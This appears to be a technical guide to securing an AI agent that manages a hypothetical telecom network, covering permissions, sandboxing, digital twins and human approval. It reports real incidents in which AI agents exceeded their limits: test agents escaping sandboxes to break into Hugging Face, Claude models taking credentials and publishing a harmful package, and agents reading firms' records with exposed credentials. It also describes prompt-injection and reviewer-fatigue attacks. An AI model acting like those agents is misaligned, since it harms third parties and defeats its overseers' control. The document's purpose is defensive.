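An attribute rule cannot reliably restrict an agent that can change the data the rule checks. The example agent can open tickets for engineers. If the rule allows it to act on any cell with an open ticket, the agent could give itself permission by opening one, either by mistake or because an attacker told it to. The rule must therefore count only tickets opened by the monitoring system or an engineer. The operator should check who can write to each attribute in its policy.

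### An instruction to the model is not a limit

Putting the whole sample policy in the agent's instructions instead would not guarantee compliance. An agent told never to tilt an antenna by more than two degrees or touch a route before one in the morning would probably comply most of the time. "An instruction to the model is not a control," Atul Arya, who runs the AI company Blackstraw, told Financial Express, an Indian business newspaper. Arya sells AI services, so he has an interest in the matter.

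Access control has to work even when the agent it restricts does not cooperate. An instruction works only if the model follows it, so it fails when the model misreads the situation, finds a loophole or follows an attacker's text instead. The policy decision point refuses a six-degree tilt in all of these cases because it evaluates the request without considering the model's reasoning.

To check whether a restriction is technically enforced or only an instruction to the model, an engineer can manually send the forbidden request to the gateway using the agent's identity, without involving the model. If the request succeeds, the restriction is only an instruction.

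Instructions don't count towards the baseline as access control, but they are still worth writing. An agent whose instructions include the two-degree rule will waste less time on requests that fail, and may find a repair within the rule. The distinction between instructions and access control can be less clear when a second AI model screens the agent's requests, which ASD's ACSC recommends as one layer among several. The screen is outside the agent, but an attacker may also be able to fool it with text, so fixed rules must check the requests it approves.

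### The confused deputy

In the invented network, even an ordinary fault report can turn the agent into a confused deputy. Suppose a technician may report faults but not change settings. He writes in a ticket that a cell near his house needs more power, and the agent increases it. A policy that checks only the agent's permissions would allow this, because the agent is entitled to make the change even though the technician is not.

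*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) found that people with few permissions could get a proprietary commercial coding assistant to take actions they could not take themselves.

The usual remedy is to check the requester's rights along with the agent's. If *U* is the set of actions the requester may take, *A* the set the agent may take and *T* the set the task needs, the agent should be able to take only the actions in all three:

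*allowed = U ∩ A ∩ T*

This rule can be applied only if the token identifies both the requester and the agent. The technician's permissions (*U*) don't include power changes, so the policy decision point refuses the request.

Applied strictly, though, the formula would also block much of what the operator wants, because the agent is supposed to repair real faults reported by technicians who couldn't make the repairs themselves. To avoid this, the operator can treat tickets only as information, give its monitoring system standing authority to request repairs, and require an alarm from that system before the agent changes anything. A technician's ticket can then help the agent find the cause of an outage, but can't authorize it to unlock a cell where the monitoring system has detected no fault. Faults that only a technician has noticed would go to an engineer.

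NIST published ten design tenets for agent identity in October 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions.

### Rights should shrink with each delegation

When an agent hands part of a job to another agent, the second agent can end up with more access than it needs. If the repair agent passes its own token to a helper that only needs to tilt one antenna, the helper can also change power and adjust settings on four other cells. The repair agent should instead obtain a new token for the helper, limited to one cell, one parameter and perhaps five minutes. In the formula, the helper's own permissions *B* are added as another set in the intersection, so the result can never be larger than any of the sets. NIST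 mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development, as a way to pass progressively narrower permissions along a chain of calls.

ASD's ACSC adds that delegations should expire, that the chain of grants should be recorded, and that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. With that record, an engineer can trace a bad antenna tilt back through the helper to the repair agent and the alarm that started the run.

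Intersecting agents' permissions does not limit the total number of changes they can make. If the repair agent may change five cells and gives each of five helpers the same limit, the helpers can change 25 cells between them. The policy decision point therefore has to count all changes under a ticket together, whichever agent makes them.

Delegating to a supplier's agent is harder still. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that once several organisations' agents interact, no single organisation can control the whole system. The invented operator can't inspect how an antenna manufacturer's agent stores tokens or which other agents it calls, but it can still decide which changes to allow. The supplier's agent proposes a change and the operator's gateway checks it against a policy written for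 that supplier, so the operator needs to trust the agent with very little.

### Agents with other people's credentials

All these rules govern access that an operator has knowingly given an agent. *AI Agents as Attack Vectors* concerns access that nobody meant to give. CERT-In, the Indian government's cyber security agency, published it on its *Advisories* page on 15 October 2026 and rated it critical.

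AI model providers had told the agency that their models had reached live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The agents went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal and confidential data. They got in with credentials and connection settings exposed in application configuration and public code repositories, and through cloud roles with excessive permissions. None of the affected organisations noticed, and each case came to light only through the provider's internal review.

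CERT-In also found criminals using open-source AI agents to attack Indian targets for money. In that campaign, the time from first access to final impact fell from days to a few hours. The attackers also returned within days to victims who had only partly fixed the problem.

The CERT-In advisory is weak evidence of how often this happens. Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* notes that the agency named neither the organisations nor the models and did not disclose how many records were involved. The advisory is better evidence of the cause, because CERT-In describes the underlying weaknesses as conventional. Agents also reused the same exposed credential in separate operations. A credential valid for one hour would have been useless the second time and would probably have expired before any agent found it.

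A telecom operator's own agent, or someone else's, may find forgotten credentials for the operator's systems. The hypothetical agent reads years of free-text tickets, and a technician may once have pasted a router password into one of them. If the agent logs in with that password, the router treats the login as the technician's, and the request bypasses the policy decision point. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find such orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access.

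Access scoping includes finding and replacing old credentials, starting with any the agent can read. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* reports that CERT-In recommends changing exposed credentials, including those in code history, and giving each agent run a short-lived, limited identity. Limiting the agent's outbound traffic also helps, because an agent can't use a router's password if it can't connect to the router.

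### How far the standards have got

An operator can build most of its access scoping from existing standards, but there is no finished guide for agents yet. A February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a NIST project to apply identity standards to agents, and was open for comment until 2 April. It consists largely of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should persist or change with each task, and how to link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. The three suggested use cases are office work, security analysis and software development, so an operator would have to adapt them to network operations. The paper also doesn't cover agents from untrusted outside sources.

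The paper drew more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes NIST's Ryan Galluzzo as saying, "Normally, standards are in a much more mature place" when such work begins. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet its ten tenets. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. Operators need not wait to adopt separate identities, short-lived tokens and checks at each call, which existing technology supports. Delegation between companies is less settled, and an operator that needs it now should keep the arrangement narrow and expect to rebuild it.

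### A permitted action for the wrong purpose

The Five Eyes scenario, in which a patching agent deletes firewall logs for an insider outside the privileged IT group, is a good test of these access controls. The agent is genuine, its credential may be valid, and it has write access across the file system.

Good scoping stops this in two ways. First, least privilege would remove the agent's permission to delete firewall logs, since installing a patch doesn't require it. Second, a check on the requester's permissions would block the deletion even if the agent's own permissions were too broad, because the insider has no right to delete the logs. ASD's ACSC separately recommends keeping agents where they cannot write to logs. In case these controls fail, the agencies want requests to delete logs held until a person has reviewed them.

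Access scoping can prevent the attack in this scenario because the harmful action needs a permission that the legitimate one does not. Suppose instead that the insider belongs to the privileged group and the patching agent has to delete old logs when a disk is full. The permissions for the requester, the agent and the task now all include log deletion. The policy can limit deletion to logs that are more than 90 days old and already copied elsewhere, which protects the evidence of a recent break-in. But if the insider wants to destroy older evidence and can tamper with the copy, the deletion will pass every check.

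The invented network has the same problem. Lowering a cell's power can reduce interference with its neighbours or cut off service to a street, and the agent, cell, parameter and value may be identical in both cases. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, but the model also generates that statement, so a manipulated agent can state a false intent. Requiring an independent alarm is stronger, because an attacker then needs a real outage or control of the monitoring system. An attacker who waits for a real outage can still misuse the repair.

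At that point scoping can only limit the size of the harm. With ten outage tickets open, the sample policy lets a fully hijacked agent alter the power or tilt of 50 cells (1.25% of the network) in two and a half hours. The agent cannot move any setting outside its permitted range. Whether 50 cells is acceptable depends on where they are. If they surround a hospital, the operator may want to set a lower limit there or require an engineer to approve each change.

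## Sandboxing: isolation, outbound traffic and test copies of the network

Access rules limit what an agent can do through its gateway, but they don't block paths around it or show in advance whether a permitted change will cut off customers. Engineers use "sandbox" for two different controls that address these problems. The first is the isolation in which the agent runs once it is live. The second is a test environment where the agent acts on a copy of the network before release. ASD's ACSC recommends both. It calls the test environment a sandbox in its advice on testing and covers the live environment under isolation.

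A baseline needs both isolation and a test environment because they fail in different ways. Isolation fails when it has a gap, which an operator can look for by trying to break out. Even a perfectly isolated agent can send a bad route through its permitted gateway. A test environment fails when it differs from the live network in a way that matters, which an operator discovers by comparing test results with what later happened. An agent that passed every test can also fall to a prompt injection later.

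### What each form of isolation leaves shared

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) treats the model as an untrusted code generator and the sandbox as part of the trusted base on which the system's security depends. The sandbox therefore has to contain the model's code even if that code is hostile. How well it does this depends largely on what the agent's software shares with the computer it runs on. The most important shared part is often the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network.

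| Form of isolation | What stays shared | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, plus any files and connections the rules leave open | A missing rule or a flaw in the kernel |
| Container | The kernel; the software gets its own view of files, processes and network | A flaw in the kernel, or a host folder or privilege that someone left attached |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides it between machines | A flaw in the hypervisor, or a shared folder or device |

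If the invented operator's agent writes and runs its own scripts to analyse measurements, it should have a virtual machine. A virtual machine takes more memory and starts more slowly than a container, but this hardly matters for an agent that makes a change every seven minutes. A container may be enough for an agent that can only call fixed tools.

A sandbox can be poorly set up. In one of the two commercial products that Eykholt and colleagues attacked in 2025, the agent's code ran in a container with no outbound limits and little filtering of requests to the kernel, and data survived from one run to the next. In a network agent, leftover data could carry an attacker's instruction from one ticket into another, so the operator should destroy the environment after each ticket and rebuild it from a fixed copy. Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. One explanation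 the researchers heard was that developers had assumed that cloud infrastructure which was safe for ordinary applications would also be safe for an agent, and developers elsewhere have probably made the same assumption.

None of the three forms limits which other systems the agent can reach over the network. Two AI companies found in 2026 that this gap is important.

### OpenAI's shared package service

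In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had no direct internet access but could install software from an internal package service that was connected to the internet. The agents exploited flaws in this service to make it send requests for them.

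According to OpenAI's technical report, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July. One then tried to connect directly to the internet. The outbound controls blocked that attempt but didn't cover the indirect route through the package service, which the agent then used to get out.

The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

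Repairing the known flaws had not been enough to keep agents off the internet. Agents had already reached it through the package service in May. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July after an outage, and agents were back on the internet within two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the research firms METR and Redwood Research examined only 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request, so the evidence for the earlier weeks comes mainly from OpenAI.

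The main missing safeguard was a barrier that would still hold after the package service was compromised. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and puts two independent layers of network isolation around them. It is also limiting outbound access to a short list of approved destinations, and isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services. A telecom operator can often go further. Its live agent does not need to install software during a repair, so the operator can install everything beforehand and remove the agent's access to the package service.

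### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude got into real organisations' systems. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, so no model had to break out of the environment.

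In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the third, it broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

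Nobody had checked the connection before the tests began or watched the runs closely enough to notice. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed either. In a letter, US Representative Casar's office criticised Anthropic for leaving the April incident undetected for about three months. A fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed later, dated from January and went unnoticed until August. The first search missed it by overlooking a set of runs that also had internet access.

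Anthropic first described the four incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. It later found that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. An operator can therefore close the connection without first deciding how much the model is to blame.

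Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to run hacking tests without internet access by default and to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it can't. The invented operator could automate the sandbox check. Each time the agent's environment starts, a script inside it would try several forbidden connections, and the agent wouldn't start if any succeeded.

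These incidents are poor evidence of how often a network agent would try to escape its sandbox, because the companies had told the models to attack something and had switched off safeguards that customers get. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its production instructions and software reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incidents are still good evidence of how well isolation holds up under attack, which matters because an attacker who takes over a network agent will try to break its isolation.

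### Outbound traffic

The operator should block all outbound traffic from the agent's environment except to destinations it has listed. The invented agent needs four destinations: the service that runs the model, the gateway to the equipment, a read-only source of alarms and tickets, and a collector for its logs. The firewall blocks everything else, including connections to the operator's other internal systems. A relay outside the sandbox can hold the key for the model service and add it to each request, so that the agent never holds it.

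Name lookups need to be restricted too. Before a program connects to a named server, it normally asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the server's address. An ordinary DNS server may pass that query to whoever runs the domain, so the query leaves the network. Someone could hide data in the name and get it out even if the firewall blocked every connection that followed. The operator should give the agent a DNS server that answers only for listed names and forwards nothing. The firewall still has to check addresses, because software can skip the lookup and connect to an address directly.

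A list of allowed destinations doesn't stop data from going elsewhere if a service on the list forwards it. Suppose the invented operator's ticket system emails an antenna supplier whenever someone updates a ticket. An agent that can write to tickets can then send data to the supplier without connecting to the internet. Whoever approves a destination therefore has to check what that service forwards and to whom. ASD's ACSC names network egress as a point where a person should approve the agent's action. Approving each addition to the list is more manageable than approving every connection.

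An allow list also can't control what an agent does at a destination it is allowed to reach. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. If an agent needs the open web, the operator can move web search to a separate agent that can't see subscriber data or reach the gateway.

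### The management network and the agent's own limits

The agent's computer has to stay off the management network so that the gateway remains the only route to the equipment. Otherwise, an attacker who escapes from the sandbox can try stolen passwords directly on the equipment.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a different approach, based on agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. To keep operations simple, the agent runs on a computer with direct access to the instrument controls, typically on an isolated private network. To compensate, the facility builds safety limits into the tools, restricts the type and rate of commands, and lets the operator override the agent immediately. This protects an instrument from a mistaken request,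 but it gives less protection if the agent's computer is compromised, since an attacker there may be able to avoid the tools. The extra gateway is justified for a telecom operator because its management network reaches thousands of sites.

A refusal also has to hold when an agent looks for another way in. In June 2026, an AI system entered Australia's Medicare portal after being refused access, and the case became public in September. TelecomTV's account doesn't name the portal, the missing safeguard or the repair, so operators can learn little from it except that denying an agent access once may not keep it out.

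Finally, the agent must not be able to change the limits around it, including the firewall rules, the list of destinations, the sandbox's configuration and the gateway's policy. OpenAI's repairs include technical controls that stop agents' workloads and compromised services from altering their own network boundaries.

This is harder in telecom than in most industries because changing the network is the agent's job. The invented agent may change routes on routers that serve a site with an outage. If one of those routers also carries traffic between the agent's computer and the gateway, a permitted route change could open a path around the firewall. The request would come from the right agent, with a real ticket and an engineer's approval. The agent's permissions should exclude every device that carries or filters its traffic, and a different team should administer the firewall under separate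 accounts. The operator should also check shared configuration stores, because an agent that may edit router settings in a store can also change its own firewall rules if they are kept there.

### Labs, replayed traffic and digital twins

Isolation contains an agent but can't show whether its next antenna adjustment will help. For that, the operator needs somewhere to try the change.

A lab contains a few real routers and radio units running the same software as the live network. Engineers can use it to check whether a command that works on one software version crashes another, or whether an antenna motor stops where it should. The lab can't reproduce 4,000 cells or the hills and buildings between them, so it is little use for predicting how tilting an antenna will affect coverage or how a routing change will affect congestion.

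With replayed traffic, the operator feeds the agent recorded alarms, measurements and tickets. Engineers can then compare what the agent would have proposed during a past storm, for example, with what they did. But the recorded data don't change in response to the agent's actions. If the agent tilts an antenna at 02:40, the measurements for 02:45 still reflect the old tilt, and if it changes a route, the recorded traffic still follows the old one. Replay is therefore useful for judging the agent's first action, but much less useful for judging a sequence of actions.

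A digital twin is a model of the live network on which the operator can test a change before making it. For routing, the twin reads the configuration of every router and calculates where traffic would go. Routers follow published rules, so if the inputs are right, the twin can determine whether all hundred cells behind a router would stay reachable. It can then repeat the calculation with each link broken in turn.

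The twin's radio results are predictions. If an antenna is 30 metres above flat ground and points six degrees below the horizontal, the centre of its beam reaches the ground about 285 metres away. Tilting the antenna up by two degrees moves that point to about 430 metres. These distances follow from simple geometry, but reception at 430 metres also depends on walls, trees and interference from other cells, which the twin has to estimate and correct with measurements.

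Simulation can also test the controls around an agent. TelecomTV reports that at a TM Forum hackathon in October 2026, 40 teams built and tested controls in a simulated telecom environment and made more than 35,000 model calls under them. The winning team stopped operations that crossed preset limits and referred the decision to a person. This is a fair test of whether a stop works in principle. However, TelecomTV gives no measure of how closely the simulation matched a live network, so passing there isn't evidence that a change would be safe on a live network.

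Test environments need isolation too, as both AI companies learned. A copy of the network may contain real passwords, and replayed tickets may contain subscriber data. The operator should remove both and make sure the live gateway rejects the test agent's credentials. Telling the agent that it is in a simulation adds no protection, and in Anthropic's tests it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as legitimate targets.

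### How a twin misleads

A digital twin can be out of date. If the hypothetical operator refreshes it every night, by the following evening it may lack all 200 of the agent's changes that day, as well as the engineers' changes. Suppose a maintenance crew removed a backup link in the morning. Because the twin still shows the link, a route that depends on it would pass the test, then take a hundred cells offline when applied to the live network. To prevent this, the system can compare the twin's record of the affected devices with their live settings just before each test, and return no result if they differ.

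Other errors come from what the twin leaves out. If two links can each carry 10 gigabits per second and are each carrying 6, a change that moves all the traffic onto one of them will overload it, and about a sixth of the traffic will be lost or delayed. A twin that checks only whether a path exists will still approve the change. To catch the problem, it needs current traffic figures as well as a map of the network.

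Rare states are harder to simulate because the operator has few records of them. In a storm, some sites are down, others run on batteries, and call traffic is heavy. A radio model fitted to ordinary weeks may forecast badly then, which is when the agent has most to do. The operator can switch off 50 sites in the twin and see what the agent proposes, which it could never do on the live network. Unless the twin runs the router's actual software, it won't reproduce a software fault that appears only when the router is overloaded.

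A twin is also better at testing a change than at testing an agent, because the agent might behave differently on a twin than on the live network. Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation and found that two newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for the model in the original incident. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems. The operator can avoid part of this problem by having the gateway run every proposed live change through the twin before executing it. This tests the change the agent proposes, regardless of how the agent behaved in earlier tests.

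### Measuring a twin's accuracy

Before relying on that check, the operator should find out how often the twin is wrong. The operator can test it on past changes by loading the network's state from before each change and comparing the twin's forecast with what happened.

Suppose the invented operator does this for 500 tilt changes, of which 20 made service worse. The twin flags 15 of the 20 as harmful and wrongly flags 24 of the 480 harmless ones. It is right in 471 cases, or 94.2%, but a twin that approved every change would be right in 96%. The five harmful changes it missed, a quarter of all the harmful ones, and the 24 false alarms are therefore more useful measures than overall accuracy.

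If the agent proposes 200 such changes a day and the same 4% are harmful, the twin would stop six harmful changes and let two through. It would also block about ten good ones, which engineers would have to review or abandon. The operator may accept two harmful tilts a day if each affects one neighbourhood and someone can reverse it quickly. It could not accept the same miss rate for routes, so it needs separate figures for each kind of change, and for storms. If its records contain only three storms, the operator should treat the twin's approval during the fourth as weak evidence and lower the number of cells the agent may change.

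## Human approval: which actions need it and when it works

An agent's request can comply with the access policy, pass a simulation and still be wrong, so operators want a person to decide on the most dangerous changes. That person can approve a change beforehand, supervise the agent while it works, or review its work afterwards.

When an action needs approval, the gateway holds the request until a named person accepts it. This is what "human in the loop" usually means, and *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) defines the term as direct human intervention inside the decision cycle. Only approval can stop a harmful change before it reaches the equipment, but the approver has to recognise the harm.

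The Australian addendum suggests a "human on the loop" model, in which a person supervises the agent while it works. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes testing this by comparing the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the time it takes to raise an alert and stop the agent under a realistic workload. Suppose raising an alert takes three minutes and stopping the agent takes another two. If the agent starts making bad antenna tilts seven minutes apart, a supervisor can stop it after the first one. If it sets a bad route, which takes effect within seconds, the supervisor can only shorten the outage.

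Reviewing an agent's actions afterward is too late to prevent a harmful change, but it can keep the agent from repeating the mistake. It requires records and someone to read them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited their coding agents' actions. There can also be too many records for people to read. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

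### Sorting actions into classes

ASD's ACSC recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility (whether engineers can restore the earlier state). The table applies these criteria to six actions in the invented network. A core router carries traffic for a large part of the network, and its filter determines which traffic it accepts.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Likelihood of error | Reversible? | Class |
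|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an alarm | None to service | Low | Nothing to reverse | Automatic |
| Tilt one antenna by up to 2 degrees | Poor reception in one neighbourhood | 4% | Yes, in minutes | Automatic |
| Restart a site | No service there for several minutes | Moderate | No, and the site may not come back | Approval |
| Change a route for 100 cells | Up to 100 cells lost | 1% | Usually, in minutes | Approval |
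| Change a core router's filter | Up to 4,000 cells lost | 0.1% | Perhaps not remotely | Approval by two people |
| Delete a log | Loss of evidence | Any deletion is suspect | No | Never |

Ranking these actions only by how often they fail would put them in the wrong order. Tilt changes fail most often but lose an average of 0.04 cells per change. Route changes lose an average of one cell and filter changes lose four, although filter changes fail least often. A filter is also harder to repair than its settings suggest, because a bad one can block the connection engineers would use to restore the previous filter.

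The class of an action can depend on the state of the network. Restarting a working site interrupts calls, but restarting a site that is already down doesn't interrupt any. The operator could let the agent restart a site without human approval if the monitoring system confirms that the site carries no traffic. The operator would first have to add restarts and filter changes to the sample policy.

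ASD's ACSC wants system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An agent that misjudges how much a change will affect can also misjudge whether it needs approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists such misjudgments among the causes of dangerous actions by its coding agent, which may mistake a shared resource for a test copy. An attacker can also mislead an agent by writing in a ticket that a filter change is routine.

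Using a separate model to assign the classes is better, but not reliable enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had an LLM sort tools by their consequences, then simulated a ban on each type of action. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have covered.

People disagree about risk too, so an operator should settle the classes in writing before launch. Otherwise, the class of a filter change could depend on who is on shift. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an LLM play three reviewers with different attitudes and rate 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, while the cautious one rated 45 safe. Real engineers may differ less.

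### What approval costs

Even if a review takes four minutes instead of the ten assumed earlier, reviewing all 200 daily changes takes 13.3 hours, while reviewing only the riskiest 20 takes 80 minutes. Those 20 can arrive at any hour, so the operator still needs a qualified person awake overnight.

Du and colleagues recommend that an operator confirm any agent action that changes the state of an instrument or can't be undone. That rule may suit one X-ray instrument, but all 200 of the telecom agent's daily changes alter the state of the network. Operators approve only 20 of them, so access limits, simulation, monitoring and rollback must protect the network from errors in the other 180. If 4% of those are harmful, that is about seven harmful changes a day that nobody approved.

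Approving each change becomes impossible during a storm. At four minutes each, approving the 30,000 antenna adjustments T-Mobile reported in January would have taken 2,000 hours. A duty manager can instead approve a plan that names the affected area, the permitted settings and an end time. There is some evidence that people examine plans more closely than single actions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), although some of those rejections are probably about preference rather than danger.

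### How well reviewers catch bad requests

The share of dangerous requests that reviewers stop is a better measure of their care than their overall approval rate. Most requests are safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. For a coding study, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

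Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had no live system of their own to protect, so an engineer responsible for a network would probably do better, but could still tire over a shift. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In its earlier test on 52 real cases in which the coding agent had exceeded its instructions, the classifier missed 17%.

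Evidence from ordinary work points the same way, though less clearly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study did not directly measure its quality.

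Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### The objection that approval becomes routine

These results support the objection that approval is often a formality. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* calls approval "nominal" when a person routinely confirms the agent's recommendation without examining its scope, evidence or effects. Nominal approval can be worse than no approval step, because other teams may drop their own checks if they assume an engineer has looked at the change.

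An attacker can also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system sent 88% of routine actions to a person, an attacker who added 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When the system sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. Turan assumed that reviewers become less reliable as their load increases, so the simulation shows the effects of fatigue but is not evidence of how fast people tire.

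If the invented operator spreads its 20 daily requests over three shifts, each engineer sees about seven, far fewer than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers did worst. But Yan's experiment suggests that sending fewer requests is not enough. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. When a model filtered the requests down to ten, people approved 46.1%. A third group wrote its own rules and received about 11 requests, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it saw.

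The third comparison is imperfect because these participants saw only the actions their rules referred back to them. Many of the actions were also minor, such as buying travel insurance for $12. Still, participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant made a request. An operator makes the same mistake if it puts every difficult action in the approval class without saying what would justify a refusal.

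Another remedy is to show reviewers what a change would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Some requests looked harmless but completed a forbidden task, such as sending an approved auditor a file that the agent had built from confidential invoices.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
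|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The summary's additional benefit is statistically uncertain, and the summary made no difference in cases that depended on a chain of several steps. Half of all requests were malicious, far more than an engineer would normally see, so reviewers may pay even less attention in real use. At 16 seconds each, one engineer could clear all 200 daily changes in less than an hour, so managers cannot assume from an empty queue that the changes were reviewed carefully.

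For a filter change, the preview should show the old and new rules, the alarm that prompted the request, the cells that could lose service, and whether engineers would keep their own access. The gateway and the digital twin should generate this information, because a manipulated agent could misstate it. The approval must apply only to the exact values shown, and the gateway should require new approval if anything changes.

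A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently approves 24% of unsafe requests, both will approve only about 6%. They probably won't be fully independent, because they see the same preview and each may rely on the other. The operator can make them more independent by hiding the first decision from the second reviewer and having that person check the live configuration. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and inspecting long runs of approvals a second time, but did not test either idea.

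An operator can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting requests it knows are bad. The gateway must discard a planted request even if someone approves it. Reid and colleagues recommend measuring how many of the planted requests reviewers catch. They also want a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or add staff.

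Suppose the hypothetical operator plants one bad request a day and its engineers catch 24 of 30 in a month. The catch rate is 80%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%. Thirty tests are enough to detect a reviewer who approves everything, but not to show that approval is safe enough for core routers. The planted requests also have to resemble real mistakes, because an engineer who catches a six-degree antenna tilt may still miss a filter with one wrong address.

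### When nobody answers

A request that nobody answers must expire without taking effect. When Anthropic's Claude Code runs unattended, it denies calls that need approval unless someone has allowed them in advance. In the invented network, the gateway could alert a second engineer after 5 minutes and the duty manager after 10, then refuse the request after 15. Approvals should expire too, because a route that was safe at 02:40 may overload a link an hour later. After a refusal, the agent should stop and hand over the fault rather than resend the request until someone approves it.

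Refusing by default can do harm when a fault is spreading, a case the Five Eyes guidance does not address. Suppose a faulty router has cut off ten cells and the agent expects the number to double every five minutes. Isolating the router would stop the spread but take all 20 cells behind it out of service. Waiting 15 minutes would leave 80 cells out of service if the agent is right, but only ten if the fault isn't spreading. If the only concern is the number of cells lost, isolating the router immediately is better when the agent has more than a one-in-seven chance of being right.

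If an engineer answers within five minutes, however, waiting is never worse than isolating immediately, because by then the fault has cut off at most the 20 cells that isolation would have cut off anyway. An operator whose engineers reliably answer that quickly at night may therefore not need to give its agent emergency powers for this fault, though the case for those powers is much stronger if engineers take 15 minutes.

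The agent's emergency powers should be a short list of actions that engineers have approved and rehearsed in advance, such as isolating one named router. Each action needs a limit on how often the agent can use it, and each use must immediately alert a person. As with outage tickets, the monitoring system, not the agent, has to confirm the emergency.

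## Logging and monitoring: recording what an agent does and noticing when it goes wrong

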